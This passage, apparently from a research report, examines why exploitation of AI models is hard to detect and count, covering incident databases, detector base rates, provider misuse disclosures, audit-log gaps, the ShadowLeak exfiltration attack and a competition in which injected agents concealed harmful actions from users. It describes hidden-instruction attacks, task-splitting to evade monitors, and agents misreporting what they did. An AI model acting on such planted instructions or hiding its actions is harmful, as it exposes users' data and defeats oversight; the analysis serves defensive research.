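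The other collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident if harm occurred, a hazard if harm plausibly could have occurred, or unrelated. The models also label the individual articles, and if those labels disagree with the event's, the most common label is used. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

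This process often records researchers' findings as harm. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) summarises flaws found by Rehberger and others that "could lead to privacy violations", but the machine-written explanation beneath it describes a "realized" attack and classifies the event as an incident. Under Kumar and colleagues' rules, the same event would be a demonstration unless someone could identify a victim. In another entry from that month, *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024), one explanation describes actual data breaches, while another, attached to a Wired article about the same research, says there was no actual harm.

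Some headlines are also misleading. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) describes weaknesses in Microsoft and Salesforce products that a security firm found and both companies patched. *Major Security Vulnerabilities in AI Systems ChatGPT and OpenClaw* (2026) combines a ChatGPT flaw that OpenAI fixed with separate reports of financial losses among OpenClaw users, so counting the entry as one harmful prompt injection would conflate two unrelated stories.

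Duplicates inflate the numbers further. The monitor attaches new articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage may become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed repeats and general stories. They estimated from OpenAI's published figures and several rough assumptions that about 4 million such conversations took place in the US that year. The two figures measure different things, since most of those conversations led to no injury that a journalist could report, but nobody would have guessed a number near 4 million from the news.

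Mengesha and colleagues explain that news databases tend to catch cases where the harm is sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and where the victim speaks English, has resources and is willing to complain. They tend to miss slow or scattered harm that is difficult to attribute, especially where those who know of it have reasons to keep quiet. By this reasoning, a customer who tricks a shop's chatbot into insulting its owner and posts a screenshot may well make the news. An attacker who quietly collects ten delivery addresses from the same shop probably won't, and neither will an applicant whose doctored CV wins an interview. The news therefore favours manipulation by people who want publicity, which thieves generally don't.

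Even when the press reports a real attack, the article may not contain enough information to establish the cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's browsing history and the reasoning that some models write out before they act. A journalist can report that an agent sent money to the wrong account without being able to tell whether a hidden instruction, a software fault or an ordinary mistake caused it.

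Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This reasoning is sound for car crashes or wrongful arrests, where each case has an identifiable victim, but not for model-level exploitation, where much of the public record consists of attacks that researchers carried out themselves. A lower bound on real exploits has to be based on cases with a documented victim and a known cause, and the registry's 44 records are a better place to look for those than the monitor's thousands.

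## Why malicious requests are hard to tell from ordinary use

An attack can appear in a catalogue of AI incidents only if somebody notices it. In ordinary computer security, software does much of the noticing. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes two main strategies for detecting attacks. Signature detection searches for attack patterns defined in advance, such as a known piece of malicious code. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or a computer and flags whatever is unusual.

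Intruders usually do something that both methods can detect, such as installing malicious software, logging in from a strange country at 4 a.m. or copying gigabytes to a server the company has never contacted. A manipulated model acts through its own valid account, on data it has permission to read, in response to ordinary language. The furniture shop's assistant sent ten customers' addresses to an attacker while doing its usual morning work.

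A signature for the hidden instruction is hard to write because an attacker can word the same request in countless ways. Anomaly detection has a better chance. The shop knows the assistant should never reply with an address other than the sender's own, and a rule blocking such replies would have stopped the leak. False refund claims are harder to catch, since the assistant should approve some refunds and an invented story about a wobbly table reads like a true one.

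Some conventional attacks are similarly hard to tell from ordinary use. Axelsson's list of what a detector should catch includes attackers with stolen passwords and employees who abuse their access, both of whom use valid accounts.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a company that runs a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 90% of the malicious requests (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate, which makes its specificity 99.9%). The detector raises 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are real.

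Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

In the example, *b* is 0.00001, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the sensitivity. Catching all 100 malicious requests would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.9% to 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut false alarms to 90, or about nine per million harmless requests (0.0009%).

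| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Axelsson considered a similar case, a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. He had no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he drew on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

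Reviewers don't have time to read every alert, so they miss attacks that the detector flagged. If the company's reviewers can read 200 of the 10,090 alerts a day, chosen at random, they will see about two of that day's 100 attacks, even though the detector flags 90% of them. Over a year, however, they would find around 650 attacks, provided they recognised an attack when they read one. The base rate can therefore explain why most individual attacks escape, but not why a company that reviews its alerts would believe there were none.

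### How far real detectors fall short

In published tests, prompt-injection detectors have false-alarm rates far above 0.0009%. Shire and Kim (2026) trained and tested several in *PIDS-Bench*. The best scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. But with 999 harmless inputs for every injection, only 7% of its alerts would be correct. At the base rate of one in 100,000 used above, the same error rates would leave fewer than one correct alert in a thousand.

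The same detector flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts that Shire and Kim took from public collections. They chose these prompts to provoke mistakes, so a typical company would see a lower rate. They also trained the detector on 419 harmless prompts that resembled attacks. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts written in that style, but stayed at 31% on the prompts from public collections.

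*LLMail-Inject* (2025), a study based on a public prompt-injection contest, tested the contest's defences on 1,000 real office emails from the archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Three of the defences raised false alarms on 4% to 5.7% of the emails, and one raised none. However, a detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless email would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none in a sample of 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.0009%, a tester would need about 330,000 harmless emails without a false alarm.

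Setting a detector to flag fewer harmless inputs also makes it miss more attacks. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), detectors set to flag 1% of harmless inputs caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks in a test set drawn from several collections. Shire and Kim's best detector caught 98% at the same setting, but on text similar to its training data, and real attackers have no reason to write that way. Testers may also choose the setting after seeing the harmless texts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) did this and notes that it favours the detectors, because a company has to choose in advance.

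A company can reduce false alerts by checking every alert a second time. If the second check kept 90% of the real alerts and only 0.9% of the false ones, the day's 10,090 alerts would shrink to about 81 real and 90 false. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both would probably flag some of the same harmless requests, such as a security trainer's sample of an attack, and the gain would be smaller. People who search the web and GitHub for hidden instructions face the same problem.

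### Requests that are harmless one at a time

The calculation so far assumes that each malicious request contains something a detector could find. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes harmful requests that a monitor can judge without context from harmful tasks split into smaller requests, which may all be harmless on their own.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive. In one case, ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious software from Russian-speaking criminals. The criminals then obtained pieces of code that were harmless in themselves, and OpenAI thinks they put the pieces together elsewhere. Flagging every request for such code would also flag many ordinary programmers.

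Other attackers give a false professional reason for their requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a China-based group told Google's Gemini model that it was a security researcher trying out a testing tool, then had Gemini analyse the results of tests against specific American targets. A North Korean group that posed as corporate recruiters looked up technical job roles and salaries at defence companies, as a real recruiter would. No detector can tell a liar from an honest professional by the text alone if both send the same words.

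Model extraction is especially hard to tell from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that any customer might write, asking its Claude model to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. In the campaigns Anthropic describes, other AI developers sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, collecting the answers to train their own models. Model inversion also relies on many ordinary-looking queries.

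Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as other users to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the odds that the account is an attacker's from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, which is still too low to be useful. Twenty independent clues of that strength would multiply the odds by about a million, making the account about ten times more likely to belong to an attacker than not. But the clues are rarely independent, because a genuine security tester also makes such requests all day. Investigators also need other kinds of evidence, such as who pays for the account or where else its owner is active.

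### An espionage campaign seen from both ends

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack whose individual parts looked very different from the whole. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

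The operators' system split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for real security firms and persuaded Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its peak the system made several requests a second.

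The attackers exploited an AI model, but their victims would have seen an ordinary intrusion. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and in one case they logged in with stolen credentials, created a hidden account and downloaded a database. A victim's investigator would look for scanning, stolen passwords and a new account, and would correctly record the incident as hacking. The speed might suggest automation, but attackers have long used automated scanners.

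Anthropic could see the attackers' requests to its model, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days its staff mapped the operation, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate. Anthropic does not mention any victim raising the alarm first. It also named no victims and published no technical traces of the attack, so outsiders have to take its description on trust.

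### What providers have found

The companies that run the models can compare requests across accounts, which no customer or victim can do. In March 2025, Anthropic described how its staff summarise large volumes of conversations to find patterns of misuse, while classifiers check individual requests and answers. Providers have since published cases regularly. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that wrote political comments for fake social media profiles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

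| Published | Provider | Campaign | Signals the provider reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Korean-speaking operators developing malicious software | Many accounts active in the same narrow periods, each on one kind of task; overlap with a campaign that another firm had described |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Espionage against about 30 organisations | Sustained activity |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Extraction by three Chinese AI developers: 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
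| February 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Extraction of Gemini's reasoning: over 100,000 prompts | Google recognised the attack in real time but did not name the signal |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Two influence operations, probably from China | Language and terminology of the prompts, hidden locations, uploaded work reports, matching posts on X |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Extraction by Alibaba: over 151 million exchanges from May to July | Metadata and irregular activity typical of services that resell access |

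Most of these signals concern accounts and their connections, so a filter that reads one request at a time would miss them. In a clear example from Anthropic's September 2026 report, an app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas wrote to at least 25,000 users in two weeks, while the apps presented the service as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude, which users could not see, looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception.

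Some large, well-documented campaigns would never enter a breach count. Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that extraction does not typically put ordinary users at risk, because it does not threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services. If so, extraction falls outside Verizon's definition of an incident, and the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would add nothing to Verizon's total. Anthropic might well argue, however, that its model's hidden reasoning was confidential.

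The provider reports also contain evidence that attacks on models are rare. Google observed no direct attacks on its models in 2025 by the state-backed groups and influence operations it tracks. The extraction attempts came from companies and researchers. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Those credentials and stolen GitHub access tokens were used in most of the confirmed breaches linked to that person. Anthropic lists prompt injection among the methods of opportunistic attackers, but these affiliates knew how to use AI and still got in with stolen credentials.

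That evidence is weaker for indirect prompt injection, in which the account making the requests belongs to the victim. The wobbly-table email would reach the provider as part of the furniture shop's normal traffic. A provider might notice the same hidden text in hundreds of customers' requests, but one email to one shop produces no such pattern. Providers also agree not to keep the content of some customers' requests, and in one of Anthropic's cases, a platform serving foreign biology researchers used such an arrangement to hide what the researchers were asking.

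Each provider also sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom keep to one platform and may use different models at different stages. Providers make up for some of this by sharing information. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company gets leads from outside partners and public sources as well as its own detection tools.

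Providers choose which cases to publish and have reasons to favor some over others. Anthropic says its September report covers the "most notable and novel" activity it has found, not typical misuse. Anthropic also supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and it presented its February findings on Chinese competitors as an argument for those limits. The findings may still be accurate, and others can check the domain names and network addresses that Anthropic published for some of the September cases. But readers can't tell from selected cases how many ordinary ones a provider left out or how many it failed to detect.

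Some figures are more complete. Anthropic reports that between March 2025 and March 2026 it banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. But one attacker can hold many accounts, not every banned user had manipulated the model, and the total depends on both how many attackers there were and how hard Anthropic looked for them.

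## What logs keep and what investigators can reconstruct

A provider's monitoring can catch an attack in progress. If nobody catches it then, an investigator may still work out later what happened, provided the right records exist. The furniture shop would depend on such records if a customer phoned some weeks after the assistant read the email about the wobbly table and asked how a stranger had learned her address.

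To show that somebody had manipulated the assistant, the investigator would need to know what the employee asked it to do, what it read, which tools it used and what it wrote. She would also need the arguments the model supplied to each tool, such as an order number or the recipient of an email. If the model wrote out its reasoning before acting, that text might show how it interpreted the hidden instruction. She would need to know which version of the model was running, because a newer one might react differently to the same email.

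### What the standard records contain

The vendor of a finished assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, keeps most of these records, but a company that builds its own agent on a model rented through a service such as Amazon Bedrock has to keep them itself.

Whenever someone uses Copilot, Microsoft automatically adds an entry to the customer's audit log. Microsoft lists the entry's main fields, which include the user, the time, the files and emails that Copilot opened, the name and version of the model, and identifiers for the prompt and the answer, but not the text of either. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) explains that an administrator who searches the log can see that a conversation took place and which files it involved. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft left out the text deliberately, for privacy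 and security reasons.

Microsoft stores the conversations elsewhere, and an investigator with the right permissions can collect them with a search tool made for legal cases. But conversations with agents that customers build in Copilot Studio may be missing, because Microsoft excludes some channels from logging and lets customers set the retention period for the text to zero days.

Bedrock's log can hold complete requests and responses, but AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that logging is off until the customer turns it on. Even then, the log misses calls that reach the models through certain other access points. A company that turns logging on after an incident will have no text from before then.

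| What the investigator needs | Who usually holds it | Copilot's audit entry (on by default) | Bedrock's log (off by default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Vendor, or the company that built the agent | Identifier only | Full text |
| Content the model read | Vendor or builder; also the owner of the mailbox or website | Names and identifiers of files and emails | Full text, as sent to the model |
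| Reasoning text | The model's provider, if anyone | No listed field | Only if the provider returns it |
| Tool calls and arguments | Vendor or builder | Items opened and plug-ins enabled; no listed field for arguments | Yes, where the model's response contains them |
| Output | Vendor or builder | Identifier only | Full text |
| Model version | Provider, and usually the customer | Name and version | Model identifier |

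Microsoft keeps Copilot audit log entries for 180 days by default, according to the auditing guide *Control 3.1*. AWS keeps Bedrock's logs until the customer deletes the logging settings. Customers often have no access to the model's reasoning text. Providers have a motive to hide it because competitors can train models on it, as attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning showed.

Even without the text, Microsoft's entry would identify the wobbly-table email among the items Copilot had read, if the shop used Copilot. An investigator could then open the email and find the white text, unless someone had deleted the email. The entry also records whether Microsoft's detectors found an indirect injection in something Copilot read, or a jailbreak in what the user typed. A company could count those flags over six months without reading anybody's messages. Low counts across many companies would be some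 evidence that attacks are rare, but they would leave out attacks the detectors missed, probably including most of those that succeed.

The EU AI Act will set minimum logging requirements for some systems. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically (European Commission, *Article 12*). Their developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*), as must organisations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). But Article 12 specifies the contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. For software that sorts job applications, it requires the recording of events "relevant for" spotting risks and monitoring the system, without mentioning prompts or documents. A vendor could argue that a log without the text of the CVs complies. Technical standards that might settle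 this are still pending, and the record-keeping guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, is not binding.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them, along with the other high-risk rules, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Outside the public sector, a hiring product already on the market by December 2027 will stay exempt until its design changes significantly. The furniture shop's assistant isn't high-risk, so these articles won't require the shop to keep logs. Six months of logs would also be too short for the slowest cases, such as the intruders who stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days in Mandiant's investigations.

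### Entries that never reached the log

Researchers have twice found that Microsoft's audit log contained less than the company's documentation describes. On 4 July 2025, while trying to get log entries for testing a product, a researcher at the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log recording any access to it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that this happened when the user asked for a summary that didn't include a link to the file. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier.

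Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It did not issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws, because customers had nothing to install. On 14 August it told the researcher that it had no plans to inform customers.

The wording of the request decided whether Copilot logged an entry, so one sentence could have kept an attack that read ten files out of the log entirely. If Copilot had instead lost one entry in ten by chance, such an attack would have escaped the log completely only once in ten billion times. Pistachio tested requests from a user, such as a dishonest employee who wants to copy files before leaving. A hidden instruction in an email might have been able to make the same request, but Pistachio did not test this and reports no attack that used the flaw.

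Companies that learned of the problem later could do little about it, because with Microsoft's default retention, the last entries from before the fix expired in February 2026. When Copilot opens a file, Microsoft logs only a Copilot interaction, not an ordinary file access. *Control 3.1* notes that Microsoft's top auditing plan keeps ordinary file records for a year but Copilot records for 180 days. Unless the company had changed the setting, the log eight months after an attack would therefore show the files employees had opened themselves but none that Copilot had opened for them.

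The second gap was in the logging of actions by people who manage agents. In August 2025, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a test agent in Copilot Studio, changed its settings and waited a day for the log to update. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of event never appeared, although Microsoft's documentation listed them: changing how users log in to an agent, changing the settings for recording its conversations, sharing it and publishing a new version.

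Someone with editing rights could have removed the login requirement, turned off conversation recording, published the agent and extracted its data through anonymous questions. The ordinary Copilot log entry would also have been missing, because Microsoft creates one only for a logged-in user. A missing login is a conventional flaw, not model-level exploitation, but an investigator would have lacked the conversations that could distinguish the two. Microsoft fixed logging for all four events by early October 2025. In November Datadog found that logging for two of them had become unreliable again, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

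Vendors do close some logging gaps. In April 2024 Office 365 for IT Pros (2024) reported that Microsoft did not capture audit events for Copilot in Outlook, where an indirect injection by email would most naturally arrive. Microsoft's current documentation lists Outlook among the applications it covers. Somebody found each of these gaps by comparing what they had just done with what the log contained, which few customers have a reason to do. The gaps are not evidence that attacks took place, but they weaken any claim based on an empty log.

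### An attack on the provider's servers

In the cases so far, the customer was at least supposed to receive the records. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack that would have left the customer almost nothing to record. Radware, a security company, tested ChatGPT while it was connected to a company's Gmail account and could browse the web. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions, like the wobbly-table complaint. When an employee asks ChatGPT to summarise the day's email, it follows those instructions, collects names and addresses from other messages, and opens a web address that belongs to the attacker and contains the stolen details.

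ChatGPT opens that address from OpenAI's servers, so in ShadowLeak no data crosses the company's network, and even a firewall that blocks every unknown website would make no difference. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the stolen data left through the victim's own software, so the victim's network could in principle have recorded it. Radware's simplest version of ShadowLeak worked about half the time, and it worked considerably more often when the instructions sounded urgent and the address looked like part of a staff-directory check.

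Radware concludes that the victim has no forensic evidence at its own boundary, but evidence could exist elsewhere. The email would remain in the mailbox unless somebody deleted it, and OpenAI could have recorded the request its servers sent. OpenAI could also search for the attacker's address across all its customers, which no single customer could do. Radware reports that OpenAI confirmed and fixed the flaw, but not whether it searched for earlier victims. For attacks of this kind, the breach count depends mostly on whether the provider keeps such records, searches them and tells affected customers.

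### The evidence in a complete log

Better logs would still leave some cases open. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with logs far more complete than most companies keep. They ran agents built on three small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in a simulated bank, on tasks such as paying a bill. In most runs they tried to add an attacker's text to a document or transaction description that the agent would read. They saved every request, tool call and result, then applied fixed rules about what the user had authorised.

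| Attack text | Runs | Incident | Not an incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 1 | 26 | 21 |
| Plain instruction | 216 | 10 | 123 | 83 |
| Instruction that also asks for concealment | 216 | 8 | 130 | 78 |
| Instruction meant to shift blame to a harmless document (never reached the agent) | 214 | 4 | 115 | 95 |
| All | 694 | 23 | 394 | 277 |

The rules left 277 of the 694 runs, or 40%, undecided. The true share of incidents could therefore be anywhere from 3.3%, if none of the undecided runs was an incident, to 43%, if all of them were. The attacks do not seem to have caused the uncertainty, because the undecided share was 44% in the runs without attack text and slightly lower in the two groups where the text usually arrived. Real investigators could settle some of these cases by asking the user what they had wanted, but the user may not remember, and investigators would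 seldom have logs this good.

Five of the 23 incidents happened in runs where no attack text reached the agent. That is 1.9% of 262 such runs, compared with 4.2% of the 432 runs in the two groups where the text usually arrived. If the 1.9% rate also applied to those two groups, about eight of their 18 incidents would have happened without an attacker. This estimate is rough because there were so few incidents, but an investigator who found the attacker's text in the log of a harmful run and looked no further would sometimes blame an attacker for the agent's own mistake.

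Yun and colleagues then tested how well a reader could reconstruct a single step. They had instructed each agent to write a short explanation before using a tool and to cite the inputs it relied on by label, such as "in-3". They chose 96 runs without regard to whether an incident had occurred, and in 64 of them an agent had supplied a specific value, such as an account number, to a tool. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as investigators and had to identify which earlier records contained the value and which of those the agent had cited.

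In one case the agent opened a file containing a bill, then sent money to the account number on it, citing the label "in-3" as its basis. Yun and colleagues gave Sonnet the log of both steps and the agent's explanation, but not the table linking each label to a record. Sonnet identified "in-3" as the bill. It gave the same answer when they added the table, which showed that the answer was correct.

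The first answer was a sensible guess, and it was correct. The bill was the only earlier record with that account number, but the agent could have been citing something else, such as the user's original request. Nothing in the material Sonnet had could rule that out. A second investigator with the same material could also only have guessed.

Twenty-eight of the 64 cases required the table. Without it, Sonnet declined to answer in two cases and made unsupported claims in 26, of which 22 were right. Luna declined in seven and made unsupported claims in 21, of which 12 were right. Nothing in the answers showed which claims were wrong. Agreement between the two readers did not show that an answer was supported, since in 11 cases both gave the same correct answer without the evidence for it. With the table, Sonnet reached a supported and correct answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21.

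Across all 64 cases, adding the table slightly raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record, from 46 to 49. The number of answers that the evidence justified, including cases where Sonnet rightly declined to answer, rose from 26 to 49. A tester who checked only for right answers would have concluded that the table made little difference.

Guessing is especially risky when an attacker may be involved, because a reader who guesses will usually pick the most ordinary explanation. That explanation is usually correct, but in an attack it is wrong. If an attacker had planted the same account number in a transaction description, a reader who guessed that the agent took it from the bill would mistake a manipulated payment for a billing error. The case would then drop out of the statistics at the third of the five steps, where somebody has to trace the harm to a manipulated model.

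Yun and colleagues also wrote a simple program that searched for the value and looked up the label. With the table, it answered all 64 cases correctly. Without the table, it answered 36 correctly and declined to answer the 28 that required the table. The results come from one simulated bank, and the study tested no human investigators, who may be more cautious than the models. The researchers removed the tables on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack them.

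### From a record to a cause

Even a supported finding in this study shows only which record the agent cited, and a different record may have influenced it. Yun and colleagues did a separate set of 54 runs using attack wording adapted from published research, and four ended in incidents. In all four, the agent's stated basis for its first harmful action left out the input that carried the attacker's text, although two of the agents had cited it earlier. An investigator who relied on those explanations would have examined the wrong inputs.

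Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that even the most careful reading of a finished log cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They propose an experiment in which the investigator restores the agent and its surroundings to a saved moment, changes only the suspect part of what the agent sees, lets it continue, and compares the result with an unchanged rerun.

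For the furniture shop, this would mean going back to the moment before the assistant read the wobbly-table email. The investigator would run it many times with the original email and many times with the white text removed. In other runs, she could replace the instruction with harmless text of the same length, to check whether any long hidden passage confuses the model. If the assistant sent out addresses in eight of ten runs with the instruction and in none of the others, she could blame the instruction with some confidence.

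She would also have to preserve the source of each piece of text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which other researchers changed only the apparent source of a false statement, presenting it as the model's own thought or as something from a user, a tool or its memory. Changing the source raised the rate at which models openly corrected the statement by 23 to 93 percentage points. A rerun based on a log that keeps every word but loses the sources could therefore be misleading.

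Many attacks fail more often than they succeed, so a few reruns provide little evidence. Yun and colleagues found one incident that qualified for such a test and reran it twice with the suspect text and twice without. The incident did not recur in any of the four runs, so they could draw no conclusion. An attack that works half the time, like Radware's simplest version of ShadowLeak, would fail twice in a row one time in four. At the 3% average success rate in the public competition, an investigator would need 99 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. The rate for an attack that has already worked is probably higher than that average, but nobody knows it in advance.

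Restoring a saved state can also introduce errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed script in place of a language model, in an environment whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final outcome was the same in all cases, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the error.

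An investigator may be unable to repeat a run exactly if the model is on a provider's servers, and would then have to compare failure rates over many runs. The provider may also have withdrawn the version the shop used. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied their full standard to a real failure. A shop could rarely meet it, because it would need copies of its mailbox and order database as they stood that morning.

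The standard is stricter than many cases require. If the hidden text asks for exactly ten addresses and the assistant sends exactly ten to the email's sender, few people would demand a rerun before blaming the text. The cause is harder to establish when the harmful act could easily have happened without an attack, such as a refund that the shop sometimes grants or a payment that the agent might have got wrong by itself. Investigators are likely to leave the cause of those cases as unknown, whether or not an attacker was involved.

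### Reasons for not keeping everything

Logging more would help investigators, but there are good arguments against it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for how programs report on their own activity, advises developers not to capture user input and model output by default. The software company TrueFoundry notes that capture is still optional in the current version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* lists privacy as the first reason, because people type sensitive and personal information into these systems. The other reasons are the size of the data and the risk of slowing the application down.

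A full log is also worth stealing. The attacker who sent the wobbly-table email got ten delivery addresses, but a thief who used a stolen password to copy six months of the assistant's complete logs would get every customer email it had read in that time. Data protection law may require a company to delete such records, and the AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where it does.

The cost of keeping logs depends heavily on scale. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 500 emails a night, calls the model 20 times for each, and each call produces 100 kilobytes of text. The logs would grow by one gigabyte a night and reach 180 gigabytes after 180 days, which would fit on a memory card. The company in the earlier example, with 10 million requests a day at 100 kilobytes each, would collect a terabyte a day and 180 terabytes over the same period, and it would have to pay to search them as well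 as store them. Microsoft also charges customers by the record for auditing their use of other companies' AI applications. For a small business, privacy is a much better reason than cost for keeping less.

A company could compromise by deleting most text after a few weeks and keeping it longer only for runs in which the agent sent something outside the organisation. That would preserve the evidence of the wobbly-table attack but not of the doctored CV, where nothing leaves the recruiter's system. Keeping the table that Yun and colleagues withheld from their readers would also add very little to the storage bill or the privacy risk, because it contains only labels and the locations of records, with no text from any user or document. The table helps only if those records are kept too.

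## Whether the person using the model notices

An investigator usually opens the logs only after somebody reports a problem, and the person using the model is best placed to report one. At the furniture shop, that is the employee who has the assistant work on the overnight email. She normally sees little beyond its summary of the morning's work.

### The concealment competition

In a public competition whose results Gray Swan published in March 2026, attackers had to hide their work from the person using the model. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models, worked on the competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in the emails, web pages and code that an agent read while doing an ordinary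 task. Dziemian and colleagues built 41 scenarios and tested 13 models.

Dziemian and colleagues used two judges to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A program checked that the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including whether the reply concealed the attack, and every score had to be above 7. Both judges were used in 32 scenarios, only the program in seven and only the language model in two.

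Of the 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Attacks worked least often on Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often on Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). In the scenario with the deadline email, every sentence in the summary could have been true even though the summary left the email out. The user could discover the omission only by going through the inbox herself, which is the job she had given the agent.

About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and in about 53% of those cases the reply did not reveal it, for an overall rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply did not reveal the action in only 24% of the harmful cases. These shares may be too high for attacks in general. Competitors saw each reply before deciding whether to submit it, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts, so they had good reason to hold back a harmful run if the reply gave it away.

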